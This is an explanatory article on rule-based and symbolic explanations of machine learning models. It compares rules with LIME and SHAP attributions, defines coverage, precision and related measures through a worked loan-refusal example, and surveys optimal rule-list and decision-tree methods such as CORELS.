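# Rule-based and symbolic explanations of machine learning models: methods, coverage, specificity and adoption

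## What is a rule-based explanation, and how does it differ from a feature attribution?

A rule-based explanation of a machine learning model gives conditions under which the model makes a certain prediction. An example is "if the applicant's income is below 30,000 and they have missed a payment, the model refuses the loan." The main alternative is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. People mostly want explanations for models too large to read, such as neural networks or ensembles of several hundred decision trees. Rules can also serve as the model itself, in which case there is no separate model to explain.

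Rules are one kind of symbolic explanation. Others include logical formulas that freely combine "and", "or" and "not", finite automata (state diagrams that process a sequence one symbol at a time) and short equations that reproduce a model's outputs. A reader can use any of these to work out the prediction by hand.

### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a lender trains a classifier on past loans. The classifier gives every applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 24,000, one missed payment in the past year and six years in the same job scores 0.68 and gets no loan.

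One explanation of the refusal is the rule above, which refuses applicants with an income below 30,000 and a missed payment. A feature attribution could instead start from the average score of all applicants, 0.30, then add 0.22 for the income and 0.25 for the missed payment, and subtract 0.09 for the steady job, for a total of 0.68.

A second applicant earns 28,000, has missed a payment and started a new job three weeks ago. Both conditions of the rule hold, so a reader can predict a refusal without knowing how the classifier uses job tenure. The reliability of that prediction depends on the rule's precision, which is the share of the inputs covered by the rule that the model refuses. The signed weights are much less useful for predicting this decision, because the 0.22 was the contribution of the first applicant's income of 24,000, and the list has no figure for an income of 28,000 or for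 three weeks in a job.

A third applicant earns 24,000 and has never missed a payment. The rule does not apply to this applicant, so it gives no reason to expect either approval or refusal. The weights can mislead here, because a reader may subtract 0.25 from 0.68 and expect an output of 0.43, which would get the applicant the loan. That estimate may be quite wrong, for reasons explained in the SHAP arithmetic below.

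*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced a widely used method for finding such rules, centers on this difference. It argues that readers can't tell which other inputs a linear explanation applies to. In one of its examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in the film review "This movie is not bad", and a reader who applied that weight to another review would misjudge the model. Another example uses real loan data from the lending website Lending Club and a model of 400 boosted decision trees. For one applicant, the method returned the rule "FICO score at or below 649: bad loan" (FICO is an American credit score). For another applicant, with a mid-range score, the rule also needed a condition on the size of the loan.

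Attributions have sizes and signs, which the rule lacks, and from them the first applicant can learn that the steady job counted in their favour. The rule is also not the only one available. *PREF-XAI* (2026), which proposes choosing rules to suit the reader's preferences, points out that the number of valid rules for a single input often grows exponentially. "Income below 25,000 and a missed payment" might fit the applicant just as well, as might a rule about the size of the loan. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which rule the applicant sees.

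### Predicates, rules, lists, sets and trees

A predicate is a single yes-or-no condition on an input, such as "income below 30,000". A rule is a conjunction of predicates paired with the outcome predicted when they all hold. The rule covers an input that satisfies all its predicates, and its coverage is the share of inputs it covers under a stated distribution.

Rule lists and rule sets differ in what happens when several rules apply at once. Suppose one rule refuses applicants who have missed two or more payments, and another approves applicants who earn more than 60,000. Both rules apply to an applicant who earns 80,000 and has missed three payments. In a rule list, the rules have a fixed order and the first that applies decides, so the outcome for this applicant depends on which rule comes first. A rule set has no order, so the two rules conflict. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025),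 in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, therefore include in their definition of a rule set a way of breaking ties and a default outcome for inputs that no rule covers.

Ordered lists may also be harder to interpret than separate rules. One reason, given in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), is that each rule applies only when none of the rules above it does. With the missed-payments rule on top, the rule below it means "income above 60,000 and fewer than two missed payments: approve", and a reader has to remember the extra condition. A variant called the falling rule list makes the order meaningful. As *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) describes it, the predicted probability must decrease from each rule to the next, so the highest-risk cases come first.

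A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, whose predicates are the outcomes of the tests along the way. Since every input follows exactly one path, the rules never conflict and they cover every input.

A model made of rules is not always readable. Siala and colleagues note that random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, also count formally as rule sets, with one rule per tree applying to each input. By that standard, the Lending Club model was already a set of rules, 400 of which applied to every borrower, and it still needed explaining. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), calls a rule-based model "simulatable" only if it is small enough for a person to think through as a whole.

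### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing attribution methods, LIME among them, share one additive form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is a base value, and $\phi_i$ is the term for feature $i$. When every feature is present, the sum should equal, or at least come close to, the model's output for the applicant. The methods compute the $\phi_i$ differently, so the meaning of these values depends on the method.

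Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of its features, and collects the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, using a limited number of features and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each $\phi_i$ is therefore a slope in a local fit, roughly the amount by which the score moves when feature $i$ is present rather than absent, among inputs that resemble this one. The terms need not add up to the model's actual output. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They chose a linear model, but their general definition also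 allows decision trees and falling rule lists as the local model. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox, replaces the linear model with a tree, so the explanation consists of logical conditions on the features.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same 2017 paper, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. The base value is the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and the expected prediction shifts at each step. The SHAP value of a feature is the shift that comes with it, averaged over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. If $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and $d$ is the number of features, then

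$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values have the additive form and satisfy three properties: the terms add up exactly to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more or the same in every combination, its term does not fall. LIME with its usual settings does not produce Shapley values, but a particular weighting of the altered copies does. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. If the risk score falls by 0.02 for every extra 1,000 of income and the average applicant earns 35,000, then an income of 24,000 is 11,000 below average and contributes 11 × 0.02 = 0.22, as in the example. A reader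 who had the coefficient could redo the calculation for an income of 28,000, but the attribution doesn't include it, and a non-linear model has no single coefficient.

Non-linear models that follow different rules can produce the same Shapley attributions. For example, one lender refuses applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, while another refuses applicants who have either. A refusal is scored as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference applicant has neither problem. Both lenders refuse an applicant with both problems, and in each case the Shapley formula assigns ½ to the income and ½ to the missed payment. The formula averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The feature added second gets the full 1 under the first lender, and the feature added first gets it under the second, so the averages are the same.

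The next applicant has a low income and a clean record. The lender who refuses only when both problems are present approves the loan, and the other lender refuses it. The additive form gives ½, which matches neither decision. This is why the subtraction for the third applicant above was unsafe. The rules "if income is low and a payment was missed, refuse" and "if income is low, refuse" distinguish the two lenders.

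The numbers also depend on the reference point. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) change only the reference point for the product of two features, which is the same function as the lender who requires both problems. If the reference applicant already has the low income, the missed payment gets all the credit. They show this for Integrated Gradients, another additive method, and the Shapley formula gives the same result. The numbers also depend on how an unknown feature is filled in. A missing income can be drawn from all applicants, or only from those who match this applicant on the known features. The two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent, and income and missed payments are hardly independent.

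Rules from the Anchors method also depend partly on this kind of choice. Their precision and coverage are proportions calculated under a perturbation distribution (the distribution of altered inputs on which the method queries the model), which someone has to choose. But the rules' conditions are explicit, so anyone can check whether a new applicant meets them.

### Rules as the model, and rules about a model

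The same loan rule could relate to the lender's decisions in three ways. It could be part of the model itself, if the lender decides only by a rule list. It could belong to a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate another model's predictions, such as a decision tree trained on the classifier's outputs for a set of applicants. Or it could explain one refusal and apply only to applicants who meet its conditions. A surrogate for the whole model is a global explanation, since it is meant to convey the model's entire logic, while a rule for one refusal is a local explanation. Surrogates need not consist of rules, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists both linear models and trees as surrogates. They are usually judged by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same prediction.

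In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the important distinction is between a model that people can read and an explanation added afterwards. A surrogate, meaning a second model built to explain the first, cannot match the original perfectly, because it could then replace it. If the surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which. It can also match the model's predictions but misdescribe how the model computes them. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an accurate surrogate could contain a rule about race, which the model never used.

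The argument from imperfect fidelity is strong against global surrogates but weaker against a single local rule, which can match the model's output on every input it covers without reproducing the rest of the model. The rearrest example is harder to answer, because a rule with perfect precision can still include features that the model doesn't use.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make the same distinction between transparent models and post-hoc explanations, then divide the post-hoc methods by how they are constructed. Explanation by simplification builds a new, simpler system from the trained model, while feature relevance computes a score for each variable. Rule extraction falls under simplification and SHAP under feature relevance. LIME is also classed as simplification because it fits a simpler model, even though its users normally see a list of weights. By output, LIME belongs with SHAP,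 so counting papers under the survey's headings would not show how many concern rules and how many concern attributions.

Rules are much older than LIME, SHAP or Anchors. Work on learning decision trees goes back at least to the 1970s, and rules were also the usual way to represent knowledge in expert systems, which imitated a specialist's reasoning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate these systems with the previous wave of enthusiasm for AI. Neural networks contain no rules that a person can look up, so researchers looked for ways to extract some, and in 1996 Craven and Shavlik published a method for training a decision tree to imitate a whole network. LIME followed in 2016. Later that year, *Nothing Else Matters* defined an early form of the anchor as the shortest rule that reaches high precision. SHAP came in 2017. The full Anchors method came in 2018 from the same three researchers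 who had developed LIME, and who by then considered linear explanations harder to apply than short rules.

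## How are coverage and specificity measured?

Researchers use "coverage" and "specificity" for several different quantities when they write about rule-based explanations. Confusing these quantities can reverse a conclusion, because high coverage is a merit in some papers and a drawback in others.

### What the words mean

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "coverage" for the number of rules in a model and "specificity" for their length. They say that adding rules improves a model's performance but makes it harder to interpret, and that long rules are also hard to interpret, so a reader would want less of both. Ribeiro and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of inputs to which a single rule applies. In that sense, more coverage is better as long as the rule stays precise.

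In a third usage, the denominator is the number of inputs in one class instead of all inputs. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) compute coverage this way in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, so a refusal rule that applies to every refused applicant has 100% coverage, even if refusals are rare. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) defines coverage similarly.

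In statistics, specificity is the true negative rate. For a refusal rule, this is the share of approved applicants to whom the rule does not apply. Long rules tend to have a high true negative rate because few inputs of any kind satisfy them, but length is a different measure, a count of the conditions in a rule.

Separate names remove the ambiguity. Coverage keeps the sense that Ribeiro and colleagues give it, and specificity is the rule's length, the number of its conditions. The number of rules is the rule count, the ratio that Kozielski and colleagues use is the class recall, and the statistical quantity keeps the name true negative rate. If $f$ is the model, $c$ the outcome in the rule, and $A(x)=1$ when the rule applies to input $x$, then

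$$\text{coverage}=\Pr[A(x)=1] \qquad \text{precision}=\Pr[f(x)=c \mid A(x)=1]$$

$$\text{class recall}=\Pr[A(x)=1 \mid f(x)=c] \qquad \text{true negative rate}=\Pr[A(x)=0 \mid f(x)\neq c]$$

On a finite set of inputs, these measures are ratios of counts. Let $P$ be the number of inputs for which the model predicts $c$ and $N$ the number of other inputs. If the rule covers $p$ of the first group and $n$ of the second, its coverage is $(p+n)/(P+N)$, its precision is $p/(p+n)$, its class recall is $p/P$, and its true negative rate is $(N-n)/N$.

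Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, notes that precision is also called rule accuracy or, in association rule mining, confidence. A more serious ambiguity is whether $c$ refers to the class the model predicts or the true class. Obregon's formula counts the true classes in the training data. When Kozielski and colleagues train a surrogate, they replace the true classes with the black-box model's predictions, which is what an explanation needs. Suppose a rule covers 150 applicants, of whom the model refuses 147, and 90 of the 150 would have defaulted. The rule's precision is 98% as a description of the model and 60% as a forecast of default.

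Even a rule's length depends on how it is counted. Obregon allows only conditions of the form "at most $t$" or "more than $t$", so "income between 20,000 and 30,000" takes two conditions. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, count the features a rule restricts, so the same interval has length one. For whole rule sets, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists several counts used in other papers, including the number of rules, the largest number of conditions in any one rule, and the total number of predicates, counting repetitions.

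### Four rules for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, and the model refuses 300 of them and approves 700. Four rules describe some of the refusals:

- Rule A: income below 30,000.
- Rule B: income below 30,000 and a missed payment.
- Rule C: both conditions of B, and the applicant is self-employed, wants more than 10,000 and has lived at the current address for less than a year.
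- Rule D: less than a year in the current job and a loan of more than half a year's income.

| | A | B | C | D | B and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants covered | 400 | 150 | 20 | 100 | 210 |
| Of these, refused | 260 | 147 | 20 | 96 | 203 |
| Coverage | 40% | 15% | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| Precision | 65% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 96.7% |
| Class recall | 86.7% | 49% | 6.7% | 32% | 67.7% |
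| True negative rate | 80% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.4% | 99% |
| Length | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 each |
| Rule count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rule B applies to 15% of all applicants and 49% of refused applicants, and a paper could report either number as the rule's coverage. Its specificity is 2 if specificity means rule length and 99.6% if it means the true negative rate.

The true negative rate is the least informative row for narrow rules. A rule that covered ten applicants, all of them approved, would be wrong every time but still have a true negative rate of 690/700, or 98.6%.

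Coverage, precision and class recall are tied together by the share of inputs that get the outcome, here 30%:

$$\text{class recall}=\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\Pr[f(x)=c]}$$

B's class recall is 0.98 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.49. Since class recall cannot exceed 1, a refusal rule with at least 95% precision can cover at most 0.30/0.95, or about 32% of applicants. B's 15% coverage is nearly half of that maximum.

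The same share also affects precision. A rule with no conditions that approves every applicant has a coverage of 100% and, on these data, a precision of 70%. If the model approved 97% of applicants, this empty rule would have a precision of 97% and pass a 95% threshold. The documentation of Alibi, a Python library that implements the Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues, warns that users may get an empty rule on very imbalanced data.

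### What an extra condition does

Coverage falls from 40% for A to 15% for B and 2% for C. Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, because anyone who meets all the conditions of the longer rule also meets those of the shorter one. For the same reason, it cannot raise class recall or lower the true negative rate. Ribeiro and colleagues use this fact to shorten their search for rules. Once they have a valid rule, they drop every candidate that covers less, since further conditions could not raise its coverage.

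Precision rose at both steps, from 65% to 98% to 100%, but it can also fall. Suppose the three approved applicants under B have all spent at least six years in the same job, and so have 17 of the refused ones. Adding "at least six years in the same job" to B gives a rule that covers 20 applicants, 17 of them refused, for a precision of 85%. Adding the opposite condition, "less than six years in the same job", gives a rule that covers the other 130, all refused. B's own precision is the weighted average of the two:

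$$\frac{20}{150}\times 0.85+\frac{130}{150}\times 1.00=0.98$$

Adding a condition to a rule splits the inputs it covers into those that meet the condition and those that don't. If the two parts differ in precision, one is more precise than the original rule and the other is less precise. A longer rule is therefore not necessarily more precise, although a search that keeps only conditions that raise precision will produce long rules that are precise but cover few inputs.

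Such a search usually has to give up coverage to gain precision. *ReasonX* (2026), which takes its rules from a decision-tree surrogate, reports that as the required precision rose, coverage fell for Anchors rules but rose for its own. ReasonX can fail to return a rule when the surrogate is not confident enough, whereas Anchors always returns one. A stricter threshold may therefore raise ReasonX's average coverage by removing hard cases, without making any rule broader. Average coverage is hard to interpret without the share of inputs that received a rule.

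### From one rule to a set

Rule B covers 150 applicants and rule D covers 100, but together they cover 210 because 40 applicants fall under both. The model refuses 147 of the applicants under B and 96 of those under D, including all 40 under both, so it refuses 147 + 96 − 40 = 203 of the 210. Overlap is the share of inputs to which more than one rule applies, here 4% of applicants.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, distinguishes this overlap in inputs from a second kind, in which rules have identical or very similar predicates. Rules can overlap in one way without overlapping in the other. B and D have no predicate in common but share 40 applicants. The rules "income below 30,000 and a missed payment" and "income below 30,000 and no missed payment" have similar predicates but can never apply to the same person.

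Completeness is the coverage of the rule set as a whole, as in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022). For B and D it is 21%. To serve as a surrogate for the whole model, the pair needs a default outcome for the remaining 790 applicants. With "approve" as the default, the surrogate agrees with the model on 203 refusals and 693 approvals, a fidelity of 89.6%, but approving everybody would already give 70%. Fidelity also does not show where the errors are. Of the 104 disagreements, 97 are refusals that no rule explains.

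The average coverage of individual rules can rise while the set as a whole covers less of the data. Rida and colleagues extracted rules from a decision tree to describe where two models disagree. In one experiment, increasing the minimum leaf size cut the number of rules from about 550 to about 1 and raised their mean coverage from 0.08% to 30%. Because the tree's rules never overlap, multiplying the number of rules by their mean coverage gives the set's total coverage, which fell from about 44% to 36%.

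Two rules conflict when they cover the same applicant but give different outcomes. Suppose rule E approves everyone with at least ten years in the same job, covers 120 applicants and is wrong about 6 of them. If an applicant falls under both B and E, one of the rules must be wrong. B is wrong about 3 applicants and E about 6, so they can conflict on at most 3 + 6 = 9. High precision therefore keeps conflicts rare, which is one reason Ribeiro and colleagues give for expecting few among anchors.

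That bound holds only for the inputs on which someone measured the precision. Siala and colleagues define two rules as overlapping if any valid input could satisfy both, whether or not it occurs in the data. A valid input breaks no known constraint, such as that an unemployed person has no salary above 50,000. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can check for overlap without any data. By this stricter standard, they found conflicts among Anchors rules too. They would also count a conflict that no applicant has yet triggered, which the figures above would leave out.

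The same logical approach identifies redundant rules. A rule is redundant if the other rules with the same outcome cover every input it covers. Although C has perfect precision, it is redundant in any set that contains B, because B covers everyone C covers.

In an ordered list, a rule's coverage and precision also depend on its position. If B comes first, D applies only to the 60 applicants whom B has not already refused. The model refuses 56 of them, so D's coverage drops from 10% to 6% and its precision from 96% to 93.3%. If D comes first, its precision stays at 96%, and B covers 110 applicants with a precision of 97.3%. Obregon measures the held-out precision of list rules on the inputs that reach them, which is the right way to judge a list but not a rule that someone reads on its own.

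### Is a precision of 0.95 established?

If the 1,000 applicants are the only ones of interest, B's precision is exactly 98%. Usually the rule is also meant for future applicants, which makes the 150 people it covers a sample. A threshold of 0.95 is common, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it for their own examples, so whether B's 147 out of 150 is enough to show that its true precision exceeds 0.95 is worth checking.

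The standard test starts by assuming that the true precision is only 0.95 and works out how often a sample would look at least as good as this one. B has 3 failures in 150, and the probability of 3 or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{150}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{150-k}\approx 0.055$$

A confidence level of 95% requires this probability to be at most 0.05, so B narrowly fails to meet this requirement. It would have met it with three more covered applicants, all refused. Equivalently, the data support a precision of at least 94.9% at 95% confidence.

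Rule C is correct on all of its cases, but it has only 20. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 would get all 20 right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The lower limit for C is 86%, well below B's. A rule without any failures needs at least 59 cases to pass the test. D has the weakest evidence of the three. It failed on 4 of 100 cases, and a rule whose true precision was exactly 0.95 would do as well or better about 44% of the time.

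Even this calculation is too optimistic if someone chose the rule for its measured precision. Suppose an algorithm examines 30 rules, each with a true precision of 90% and 20 covered cases. Each rule has a 12% chance of a perfect score, and if their samples are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 98%. The algorithm then reports 100% precision for a rule that will be wrong on one in ten new cases. Obregon connects this effect with the "winner's curse" and points out that rule-extraction algorithms repeatedly select on measured precision as they combine and prune rules.

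The straightforward remedy is to measure the chosen rule again on data not used to choose it. Another is smoothing, which pulls extreme proportions from small samples towards a prior guess. For two classes, the Laplace correction adds one imaginary case of each class, so the estimate becomes $(p+1)/(p+n+2)$. C drops from 100% to 21/22, or 95.5%, while B drops only from 98% to 148/152, or 97.4%, which puts B ahead. The m-estimate works the same way but lets the user choose the prior guess and how many imaginary cases it is worth. Smoothing makes the ranking of rules more sensible, but a smoothed estimate of 95.5% does not prove that C's precision exceeds 95%.

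A method that can query the model can solve this problem more easily by generating more cases. If B kept failing in 2% of cases, using 300 draws instead of 150 would lower the probability from 0.055 to below 0.01. Ribeiro and colleagues sample altered inputs until they can decide whether a rule meets the threshold, with an allowed error probability of 5%. The resulting guarantee applies to those altered inputs, which may be quite unlike future applicants.

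### Coverage of what?

Sampling error is a smaller problem for coverage, where the choice of distribution can matter far more. B's 15%, measured on 1,000 applicants, has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 samples by default, which would reduce the margin to 0.7 points.

The coverage of rule B depends on how applicants are sampled, even when the rule and the model stay the same. Suppose 20% of applicants have missed a payment. B covers 15% of the real applicants, because low incomes and missed payments tend to occur together. If a method draws each feature independently from the data, that link disappears and B covers 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%. If it draws incomes evenly between 0 and 300,000 and tosses a coin for the missed payment, B covers 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%.

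Precision also changes with the distribution, because each distribution weights the kinds of low-income applicant differently. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and take the remaining values from other rows in a dataset. An income of 24,000 and a missed payment may then be combined with the mortgage and job history of somebody who earns 150,000. Such applicants are rare and may be absent from the training data, but the model's predictions for them still count towards the rule's precision. The rule's precision could be higher or lower on real applicants who meet both conditions.

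For text, the distribution depends on the sentence being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues replace some of its words with similar words of the same part of speech, so the coverage of the rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" is the share of one review's variants that contain both words. The share of all film reviews that contain both would probably be much smaller. Alibi can replace words with a placeholder for unknown words, with similar words, or with words proposed by a language model, and each option defines a different distribution. For images, Alibi covers the regions outside the rule with their average colour or with part of another picture.

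Even a single paper may use several distributions. *Anchors* defines coverage on altered inputs, reports it for simulated users as the share of a test set, and in its user study uses the share of cases for which a participant made a prediction. Participants who had seen no explanation made one in 79.6% of the cases from an income dataset, so this last measure depends on people's confidence as well as on how widely a rule applies. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) measures fidelity among inputs with altered features in one comparison and among inputs with altered concepts in another. This is meant to be fair to the methods within each comparison, but readers cannot compare figures across the two.

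A coverage of 10% in one paper and 20% in another is weak evidence that the second method finds broader rules. Comparing the methods requires the same model, the same inputs to explain and the same distribution, preferably one that resembles the cases where people will use the rules.

### Averages and demographic groups

A single figure for all applicants can also hide large differences among them. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 800 from a majority group, of whom the model refuses 200, and 200 from a minority group, of whom it refuses 100. Rule B covers 120 majority applicants, all of whom are refused, and 30 minority applicants, of whom 27 are refused.

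| Rule B | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Precision | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Class recall | 60% | 27% | 49% |

The rule explains 60% of refusals in the majority and 27% in the minority, and all three of its errors concern minority applicants. Checking coverage alone would miss these differences because coverage is identical in both groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern of errors, since three errors distributed at random among the 150 covered applicants would all fall in the minority less than 1% of the time.

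Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ask whether rules have equal precision and coverage across demographic groups, but their survey includes no measurements that answer this. The closest evidence concerns the fidelity of surrogate models. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports a fidelity gap of 4.5 percentage points between groups for a decision tree that imitated a logistic regression on an income dataset. Across its experiments, fidelity was generally lowest for minority groups, though which group had the lowest fidelity depended on the dataset, the original model and the surrogate. The gaps were often larger when explanations used fewer features, especially for local explanations, so a preference for short rules could widen them.

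The size of such a gap depends on how one computes it. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures: how far the lowest group falls below the average, and the mean difference between groups. If fidelity is 96% for the 800 majority applicants and 86% for the 200 others, the average is 94%, which is close to the majority's figure because most applicants belong to that group. The shortfall is then 8 points, and the difference between the groups is 10.

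Dividing cases into finer groups again leaves small samples. A rule might work well on average for women and for minority applicants but fail for minority women, and perhaps only 15 of B's 30 minority cases could be used to check this. Popoola and Sheppard describe a measure of explanation stability for such intersecting groups, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall mean. This is the same idea as smoothing a rule's precision. It reduces false alarms but makes a real difference in a small group harder to see.

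*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes a significance test for differences in explanation quality between groups, but does not treat a difference in the number of features as a fault in itself. The model itself may use more features for one group, or have a more complicated decision boundary within it. Longer rules for that group would then be accurate, and shortening them to match other groups' rules could lower their precision.

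## When can a rule list or decision tree replace a more complex model?

A lender can replace a complex classifier with a rule list if the list predicts defaults about as well and is short enough to read. Finding such a list depends partly on the data and partly on how thoroughly the learning algorithm searches.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

Most decision trees come from greedy algorithms such as CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993). These algorithms try every feature and threshold, keep the single split that best separates the outcomes, divide the training data in two, and repeat this within each part. They stop at a size limit or when all the examples in a part have the same outcome. Afterwards they may prune branches that contribute little, but they never go back to choose a different first split.

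Tree-growing algorithms such as CART usually choose splits by a measure of impurity rather than by accuracy. Suppose 1,000 past loans include 300 defaults, and the split "income below 30,000" puts 160 of the defaults among 400 borrowers and the other 140 among 600. Most borrowers in both parts repaid, so the tree predicts repayment in both and makes 300 errors, as many as without the split. An algorithm that counted errors would therefore stop. CART uses Gini impurity, the chance that two borrowers drawn at random from the same part had different outcomes. The split lowers it from 0.42 to an average of about 0.41, so the tree keeps growing.

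The split that is best on its own may be a poor first split for the whole tree. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with finished games of tic-tac-toe, which player X can win in eight ways. Its method found a list with one rule for each winning line and classified every test game correctly. CART got 90% right and C5.0, the successor of C4.5, got 94%, although a tree that makes no mistakes exists. The winning lines are hard to find one square at a time because no single square decides a game.

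### Searching for the best list or tree

Exact methods score complete models instead of single splits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, which looks for the rule list $d$ that minimizes

$$R(d)=\ell(d)+\lambda K$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and $K$ is the number of rules, not counting the default at the end. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a method that uses the same objective for trees, but $K$ counts leaves instead of rules. GOSDT can also replace the error rate with measures better suited to rare outcomes.

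Checking every possible rule list is impractical. In one CORELS experiment, about 122 candidate conditions could form roughly 25 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS therefore builds lists from the top and uses lower bounds to discard large groups of lists at once.

Suppose the best list so far has two rules and misclassifies 160 of the 1,000 borrowers. With $\lambda=0.01$, it scores 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18. The algorithm now considers lists that begin with "if income is below 30,000, predict default". If this rule misclassifies 175 of the borrowers it covers, every list that begins with it scores at least 0.175 + 0.01 = 0.185, because later rules can't correct the first rule's decisions. The algorithm can therefore drop all these lists without examining them. If the rule misclassifies only 165 borrowers, the lower bound is 0.175, so a list with just this rule and a prediction for everyone else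 might still score below 0.18. Any further rule would raise the bound to 0.185, so the algorithm checks the short list and drops the longer ones.

Another bound sets a minimum coverage for each rule. Deleting a rule removes its penalty of $\lambda$ and can cause new errors only among the cases that the rule decided, so each rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases, here 10 of 1,000. CORELS also compares lists that contain the same conditions in different orders and extends only the best of them.

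When CORELS finishes its search, it has proved that no list in its search space scores better than the one it returns. Most of the running time goes into that proof. On records of police stops in New York, with $\lambda=0.01$, CORELS found the best list in about a hundredth of a second and needed 70 seconds in total. With $\lambda=0.0025$, which allows longer lists, the run took about 27 minutes.

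Optimal trees are harder to find. GOSDT solves the two branches of a split as separate problems and stores the solutions, so it can reuse them when other splits lead to the same group of cases. Numerical features make the search especially hard because every gap between neighbouring values is a possible threshold. Lin and colleagues show that skipping some of these thresholds, a common shortcut, can lower the best achievable training accuracy, from 93.5% to 92.2% in their example. Newer methods are faster but less certain to find the best tree. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a boosted-tree model to guess parts of the solution, and *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) searches thoroughly near the root and greedily below a chosen depth.

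In all of this work, "optimal" means optimal only for the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and the candidate conditions. CORELS therefore cannot find an income threshold that is not among the candidates.

### Two published lists and their accuracy

The best-known CORELS list predicts whether people charged with a crime in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years. The data come from the news organisation ProPublica and cover 6,907 people who had received a score from COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment. The list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no new charge for everyone else.

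On held-out data, CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. COMPAS is a weak stand-in for complex machine learning, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its formula would be readable if the company published it. Random forests, AdaBoost and support vector machines are a more informative comparison, and Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference there either. But they gave those methods the same coarse yes-or-no features, with age in bands, and left the settings at their defaults. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a tuned model with exact ages and fuller records would do better.

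Letham and colleagues predicted strokes from a much richer set of features, with over 4,000 drugs and conditions recorded for 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation. Of these patients, 14% had a stroke within a year. Their method, Bayesian rule lists, starts from a prior distribution that favours lists with few rules and few conditions per rule. It then repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule at random, and tends to keep changes that improve the balance between fit and brevity. This produces a large sample of plausible lists, from which the method picks a probable one of typical length.

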